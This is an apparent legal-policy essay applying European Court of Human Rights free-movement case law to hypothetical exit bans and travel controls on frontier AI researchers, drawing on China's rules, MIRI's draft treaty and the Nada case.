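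The Court has no jurisdiction over China, so the analysis below is hypothetical and covers how the two measures would fare if a state bound by Protocol No. 4 adopted them.

The Court has held that having to ask permission each time one wants to leave the country is inconsistent with freedom of movement, whether or not the authorities grant it. Pre-approval would therefore count as an interference, and researchers could complain even if officials had granted all their requests.

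The system would probably fail at the next stage, lawfulness, because the rule is unpublished and nobody outside the government can say who is on the list. The government could cite the Exit and Entry Administration Law, but that law lets departments decide that a particular departure is dangerous, which is different from requiring people to ask before every trip. The judges could end their analysis there, as they did with the last eight months of Soltysyak's ban.

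If the government published the rule, it would then have to name a permitted aim. Protecting military uses of AI would qualify as national security, but catching up with the United States commercially would not be a permitted aim, because the protocol leaves out economic aims. The Court is generous about aims and would probably accept a government's claim that its purpose was security, though it might be more sceptical here than it was about rocket engineers.

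China could defend the suitability of a travel ban better than Russia could. It still censors the internet and closely monitors domestic communications, much as the Soviet Union did when its travel ban still served a purpose, so a ban would close one of the remaining ways for secrets to get out. Awkwardly, this reasoning would let a state justify one restriction by pointing to others. The judges described the Soviet system without approving of it, and they would surely be reluctant to reward a government for keeping part of such a system. China's argument is also weaker because its AI engineers have far more contact with foreign colleagues than Soviet rocket designers did.

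The Court's charge of inconsistency would not apply either, since China, unlike Russia, restricts people during the work itself.

Because officials look at each trip, pre-approval could in principle take account of a dying parent or a two-day conference, which the Russian rules did not. For this to count in its favour, the system would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. Without these, a researcher is in some ways worse off than Boldyrev, who knew when his ban would end.

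Extending the travel controls to researchers' families would be the hardest part to defend. A seven-year-old knows nothing about training AI systems, and neither do most spouses. The most likely purpose is to make sure that the researcher comes back, and the extension may well achieve that and still be disproportionate. In *Baumann* the Court found a violation where France had kept the passport of a man it was not investigating, and a child has given even less cause for suspicion. A government would have to show why restricting the researcher alone was not enough, and it is difficult to imagine an answer that did not amount to using the family to guarantee the researcher's return.

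### Article 4 under the Court's tests

The technology clause of Decree 841 would initially fare better under the Court's case law. It is published, it names the departments that decide, and it applies to people who have broken a rule, whereas Russia's ban was not a punishment and covered everyone with a clearance.

The clause is still loosely worded. It covers citizens who violate unnamed "other regulations", and the violation need only be one that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The Court accepts some vagueness in security laws if there are safeguards against abuse, so much would depend on Article 6 of the decree, which requires the authorities to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to contest it. They need not do so if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

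The exception could easily leave the rule with little effect, because a ban that protects technological security will often involve national security too. An engineer might then learn of the ban from a border officer, much as Popov learned of his at Gatwick. Someone who does not know the reasons for a ban cannot properly argue about whether it is proportionate, as *Stamose* requires.

Another gap in the clause is that its test is whether the violation may endanger security, not whether the person's departure would. An engineer who once emailed controlled code to a foreign client broke the rules from his desk, and keeping him in China would not stop him from doing it again. By contrast, if a founder is about to move his whole team to Singapore, the journey is part of the transfer. A European court would want officials to explain which kind of case they had. The Court asked for the same kind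 of concrete evidence in *Vlasov and Benyash*.

The Court would probably find a violation if officials used the missing time limit to impose indefinite bans. A Chinese citizen who breaks a technology rule faces a ban with no stated end, while the ban for going abroad on forged papers lasts at most three years. Russia's bans at least had a maximum length. A European version of Article 4 would need one too, or at least the regular reviews that the Court required in *Riener*, with the department proving the danger again each time.

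The clause might survive with those changes and a finding in each case that travel itself added to the risk. It would then cover only people who had already done something wrong, not the much larger group under pre-approval, who are restricted because they are good at building AI.

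## What the reasoning implies for frontier AI researchers

A government could have a non-economic reason to keep AI researchers at home. A hostile state or private group might be trying to build a dangerous AI system in secret, and someone who has worked at a leading company could help it succeed sooner. A company can keep its trained models on guarded computers, but researchers carry frontier AI know-how with them, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build the most capable systems. Keeping that know-how away from a secret project is a national security aim, which Protocol No. 4 permits. The dispute would be about whether a travel ban is necessary, the question on which Russia lost.

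### Proposals to monitor researchers

The most detailed plan for limiting frontier AI by treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft of a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. The draft caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model and bans research that would make training much more efficient. Governments would check compliance with the research ban partly by watching people.

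Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the banned research, with the researcher's home state overseeing the interview. Authorities could track where these people work and place auditors in organisations that do similar work. Each country would also have to punish anyone who broke the ban.

The draft contains no exit ban, and its few provisions on travel mostly protect it. Article X lists "restriction of movement" among the kinds of retaliation against whistleblowers that governments must prevent. Governments must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe-conduct travel documents. Article XII mentions visa bans as a step to try before using force against a project, but a visa ban keeps a person out of one country and does not stop her from leaving another.

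*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the drafters, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. They include interviews, lie detectors, software that monitors work computers, and sting operations that offer researchers illegal work. The list does not include an exit ban either. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression.

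Scher was willing to consider lie detectors and stings, so reluctance to burden researchers probably does not explain why the plan omits an exit ban. A ban would also interfere with the rest of the plan, because a whistleblower who cannot leave the country cannot accept asylum, and a government with its own secret project would welcome a lawful reason to keep its staff in the country.

The MIRI researchers also mention two ways governments dealt with Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, gave nuclear researchers peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. A few years later, Russia kept Bartik in the country by refusing him a passport. Other governments had by then already tried paying scientists like him or inviting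 them in.

Writers who worry about competition with China have also mostly avoided proposing exit bans. Alexander Yen, a researcher at Oxford, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* that Western countries became centres of science because talented people could come, work and leave. He opposes copying China's controls, but thinks that a state that pays for someone's training may ask for cooling-off periods, repayment or reports after the job ends. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, want American laboratories to vet individual recruits according to risk, which would reduce the number of untrustworthy people who learn secrets.

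### What a researcher can send from home

The Court told Russia that Soltysyak could pass on what he knew about rocket launches without going abroad. This applies even more to AI training methods, which may fit into a few pages of code or a short conversation. Scher thinks such secrets are hard to protect because they are so small. A researcher barred from leaving France could still describe one over the phone.

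She could also do much of her work for a foreign project from home. A weapons designer has to test hardware beside colleagues, but AI researchers often run experiments on chips in another city or country. The MIRI draft covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and it would make each government responsible for stopping the part in its own country.

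However, skill is harder to send than code. Scher cites people in the industry who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so finding the good ones takes expensive tests. A researcher who has seen many of these failures learns which ideas are worth testing, but she may not be able to write down how she knows. Contracts and trade-secret law can stop people from revealing particular facts, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), they do not stop this kind of expertise from spreading as people change jobs.

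Few people have the most valuable skills. The MIRI researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. If that is roughly right, a secret project could gain a lot from a single recruit.

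Two cases that Yen discusses suggest that working in person matters. Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher, left the University of California in 2020 to work at a well-funded institute in Beijing. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted of hiding his links to a Chinese recruitment programme, is rebuilding his research in Shenzhen. Both could have given advice by video, but their hosts wanted them there. However, neither joined a secret project, and a laboratory may also want a famous scientist for prestige or to train students.

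China's rules treat both staff travel and cross-border guidance as risks. Yen notes that regulations in force since July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, and also cover "providing technical guidance across borders". Travel controls alone would not restrict that guidance.

A secret project might prefer to have the researcher on site, because intelligence agencies may be listening to well-known researchers' calls and the project may cut its computers off from the internet to avoid detection. But a well-known researcher who moved abroad and stopped answering colleagues would also attract attention, especially if the authorities were tracking where she worked.

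A government has a reasonable argument for stopping a researcher from working full-time for a secret project abroad, but hardly any for stopping her from spending a week with her parents. She could pass on her years of experience no better during a week's visit than in calls from home. The three Russian judgments concerned private trips, so they leave more room for limits on taking a job abroad. But someone can leave for a holiday and then start work, and officials cannot tell which she intends without evidence about her.

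Governments can also watch chips instead of people, though this works better for training models than for developing new methods. Scher reports an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. Nobody can reliably find every group of eight chips, and this is the best argument for watching researchers. Training a powerful model takes far more computing capacity. The MIRI researchers calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit in their draft, so anyone who wants to reach it faster needs a larger installation, which is easier to find.

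The argument for exit bans also weakens as AI systems take over research. Scher expects that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need only computing power, not human experts. An exit ban would then restrict people the project no longer needed.

### How fast AI secrets age

AI methods improve so quickly that a secret may be worth little within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and uses it to estimate that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer needs about a sixth of the computing power to match the previous year's result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year. The table shows what each rate implies if it stays constant.

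| Time since last access | Gain at threefold a year | Gain at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | About 7,800 times |

If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train with the methods a researcher knew on her last day at work, five years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency would cut that to about 1.3 × 10²¹. Nobody knows whether the pace will last that long. But even at the slower rate, a researcher at the end of a five-year ban would remember methods that need more than 100 times as much computing power as the latest ones.

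The table shows how far methods as a whole have advanced. The lag between the leaders and public knowledge is a better measure of how long one company's secret stays secret, and Scher puts that lag at perhaps several months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

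At sixfold a year, a lead of three months is worth 1.6 times the computing power and a lead of seven months about 2.8 times. So a secret project without the researcher could make up for lacking her methods by using up to about three times as many chips. This probably understates what she knows, since companies do not release everything they have. Some secrets may also enable new abilities that extra chips would not provide, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Still, a five-year ban would last about eight to twenty times as long as the estimated lead. Russia applied the same five years to rockets, whose designs can stay in service for decades.

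A few methods stay useful much longer. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that the MIRI researchers cite. If Google researchers had kept it secret instead of publishing it in 2017, an employee who knew it could have helped a rival for years, until someone else thought of it. Judgement about which experiments to run probably stays useful for a long time too.

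There are two serious objections to treating the speed of progress as a reason for short restrictions. The first is that a secret project could build something dangerous without leading the field, since two-year-old methods with many more chips might be enough. This is true, but methods that old are mostly public, so the project could use them without recruiting anyone. The objection is therefore a better argument for controlling chips than for controlling people.

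The second objection is harder to answer. If governments agreed to halt development and the halt worked, secrets would no longer become outdated. The best unpublished methods on the day it began would still be the best ten years later, because nobody could lawfully do the research to replace them. Scher guesses that a halt would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, so outsiders would be slow to rediscover what the companies knew. A researcher's knowledge could then remain dangerous for as long as the halt lasted.

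That would make a long exit ban more useful but also a much heavier burden. The MIRI draft treaty has no end date, though governments would hold a conference to review it every three years. It is unclear what should end such a halt, so Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing treaties and proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. A researcher who was thirty when the halt began might be under an exit ban until she retired. The Court found a nine-year ban too long for a Bulgarian tax debtor whose case nobody had properly reviewed.

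Leaks would also undermine such a ban. Hundreds of people may know a company's methods, and once one of them has given a method away, stopping the others from travelling no longer protects it. Similarly, the Dutch government lost the *Bluf!* case because too many people had already read the security report it wanted to withdraw. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how to limit the spread of secrets that have already leaked.

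### One researcher and five measures

Suppose a French researcher resigns from a frontier company's laboratory in Paris after four years. She remembers an unpublished training method that the company still uses and has helped rescue several large training runs. Her parents live in Brazil. She has not chosen her next job, and at first nothing suggests that she would help a secret project. France, which has ratified Protocol No. 4, considers five measures. In the table, a "lead" is the three to seven months by which public models trail.

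| Measure | Suitability | Individual assessment | Duration | Less restrictive means | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year blanket ban | Poor for the method, partial for her skill | None | Many times the lead | Several | Violation |
| Pre-approval of every trip for one year | Partial, since an approved holiday can become a job | Possible for each trip | Longer than the lead | Travel notice | Probably a violation |
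| Three-month ban based on specific evidence | Good, if the state uses the time | Yes | Within the lead | France must explain why a warning or a charge is not enough | Could survive |
| Travel notice and a debriefing for six months | Modest | Less important, as the burden is light | Close to the lead | Penalties alone | Probably survives |
| Penalties for disclosure alone | Good for the method, weaker for her skill | At trial | As long as the method is secret | None needed | No interference with the right to leave |

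France could defend the five-year ban better than Russia defended its own, because it could argue that her skill is worth more in person. But the ban would also stop her from visiting Brazil, where that argument does not apply. France also could not claim that it had too many people to assess individually. If the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, the number in Paris is small enough for officials to look at each person.

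The burden would also be unusually widespread, because many AI researchers work far from their families. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a survey that found 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. For many of them, a blanket ban in Europe or America would mean years without seeing their parents, as Boldyrev's ban did for him.

**Pre-approval** would let officials allow the trip to Brazil and refuse a move to a suspicious employer. But an official who knows little about her would have to guess, and would get more blame for a wrong approval than for a wrong refusal. A version might survive if officials had to approve a trip within days unless they had evidence against it, and if she could appeal quickly to a judge. It would then work much like travel notice combined with a power to impose a short ban.

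**The short ban.** Suppose French intelligence learns that a company acting for a secret project has paid the researcher and booked her a one-way flight. The danger is specific, and travel would increase it because the project evidently wants her in its laboratory. Officials could give a judge reasons that concern her alone.

Even so, she could send the method that night. She would also lose very little of her skill in three months at home, so the ban would only postpone her departure. The ban makes sense if the police use the time to investigate her, or if the government warns her what the company really is or acts against the project. The Court accepts travel restrictions on suspects awaiting trial for roughly this reason. If France did nothing in those three months, a second ban on the same evidence would be hard to justify.

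**Travel notice and a debriefing.** For six months, she would tell a security agency where she was going and, when she returned, whether anyone had asked about her work. Scher notes that employers who handle sensitive information already use debriefings, and Boldyrev gave the Russian army similar notice before each visit to Estonia. The duty would probably count as a light interference. In *Denizci and Others v. Cyprus* (2001), the Court treated police monitoring of people's movements, with a duty to report, as an interference with free movement inside a country.

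The measure would do little against a researcher who meant to help a secret project, since she could lie. It would do more for an honest researcher who does not realise that a friendly investor works for a foreign intelligence service. Asking her about approaches might reveal the recruiter, which would also protect her former colleagues. France would have to choose its questions carefully, because the Convention protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but it could require her to report approaches by others without forcing her to confess to a crime.

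**Penalties alone.** A law against disclosing the method would apply wherever she was, and would cover a telephone call from Paris, which an exit ban would not prevent. It would also leave her free to travel. Its main weakness is that France could not easily enforce it against someone who never comes back. It is also poorly suited to controlling how she uses her skill, since trade-secret law generally lets workers take their experience to the next job. France could fill that gap by making it a crime to work for a secret project that is trying to build a dangerous system, though prosecutors would have to prove that she knew what the project was.

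No measure on the list stops a determined researcher who leaves before anyone suspects her. The five-year ban comes closest, but it does so by also keeping every researcher who would have come home from travelling. Penalties for everyone, notice requirements for people who have recently left, and a short ban in the rare cases where there is evidence would leave most researchers almost as free as before, and each measure could be justified on its own.

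### Whether a treaty would change the result

France might argue that an international agreement required it to keep researchers at home. The closest precedent is the Swiss travel ban on Youssef Nada, which followed a UN Security Council sanctions list. The Council's binding decisions take priority over other treaties under Article 103 of the UN Charter.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) shows how long a person can remain on such a list after the suspicion has gone. The UN listed Nada in November 2001. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in May 2005 because they could not substantiate the accusations, but the Swiss government said it could not remove his name from its own list while the UN kept it on theirs. The UN refused to remove his name in 2007 and would not say which country had objected. Switzerland's highest court then dismissed his appeal,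 holding that the sanctions prevailed over all but a few of his most basic human rights, such as the prohibition of torture.

According to the human rights group JUSTICE's summary, *Nada v Switzerland*, the Strasbourg judges held that the UN had not prescribed one way of carrying out the sanctions, so Switzerland had "limited but nevertheless real" room to soften them. The history of the case partly supports them. Nada crossed the border on a special permit until October 2003, and the canton of Ticino withdrew it only after UN monitors complained. He had also not used every procedure for requesting an exemption, but according to Northeastern University School of Law's *In Nada v. Switzerland, ECHR Finds Swiss Implementation of UN Counter-Terror Sanctions* (2012), the Court held that this did not matter because the harm came from putting him on the list (§ 144).

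In their *Joint Concurring Opinion*, Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012) reached the same result but had "considerable doubts" that Switzerland really had any choice. In *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), about frozen assets, the Court went further, holding that Swiss courts should have reviewed the measures because nothing in the UN resolutions explicitly prevented them from doing so. A separate opinion on the legal database Lexploria called the approach arguable in *Nada* and unacceptable in *Al-Dulimi*.

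This reasoning would give France little protection under a treaty like MIRI's. The draft requires governments to prevent banned research but lets them decide how, and it does not mention exit bans. A government that chose to impose one would have far more freedom than Switzerland had, so it would have to defend the ban in the ordinary way. The treaty would also lack the priority that Article 103 gives to the UN Charter, unless the Security Council made its terms binding.

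A treaty that expressly required every member to stop its researchers from leaving would be a harder case. The Court holds that states stay responsible under the Convention when they take on new international duties. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), it was willing to presume that a state had respected the Convention if the state had no discretion and the organisation giving the orders protected human rights about as well as the Convention does. MIRI's draft would probably not qualify, because it lets governments raise disputes with a council whose only initial members are the United States and China but gives ordinary researchers nowhere to complain. An exit ban under the draft would need an independent body to which researchers could appeal.

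*Nada* also contains a strict version of the test of less restrictive means. The case summary *Nada v Switzerland (GC)* quotes a passage saying that a measure is necessary only if the state can rule out an alternative that would serve the same aim with less damage to the right. Under that test, France would have to show why notice, debriefings and penalties would fail before it could keep the researcher in Paris. But the Court does not always apply the test so strictly. Seven months later, in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a general ban on political advertising on television without requiring Britain to show that a milder rule would fail.

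If most European states had joined a treaty that limited researchers' travel, France would not be alone in restricting it, as Russia was, and the Court might not ask for a particularly compelling justification. France would also have a better case for using Article 15 to suspend the right to leave, because a secret project might threaten "the life of the nation". It would still need evidence that the danger was imminent, and the Court would ask whether the situation strictly required an exit ban.

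Monitoring under the treaty might also make a travel ban more effective, as Soviet censorship once did. If officials read researchers' work messages, reviewed their papers and interviewed them regularly, a trip abroad would be one of the few ways left to pass on secrets. Judges could no longer say that the researcher was free to send everything from home, though they would probably be as wary of this argument as of China's.

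However, that argument would apply only to travel to countries outside the treaty, where a researcher could escape monitoring. If she flew from Paris to another member country, inspectors there would have the same powers, and the local authorities would have the same duty to stop a secret project. France would therefore find it easier to defend a limit on taking AI work in non-member countries, with exceptions for family visits, than a rule that kept her from seeing her parents in Brazil after Brazil had joined.
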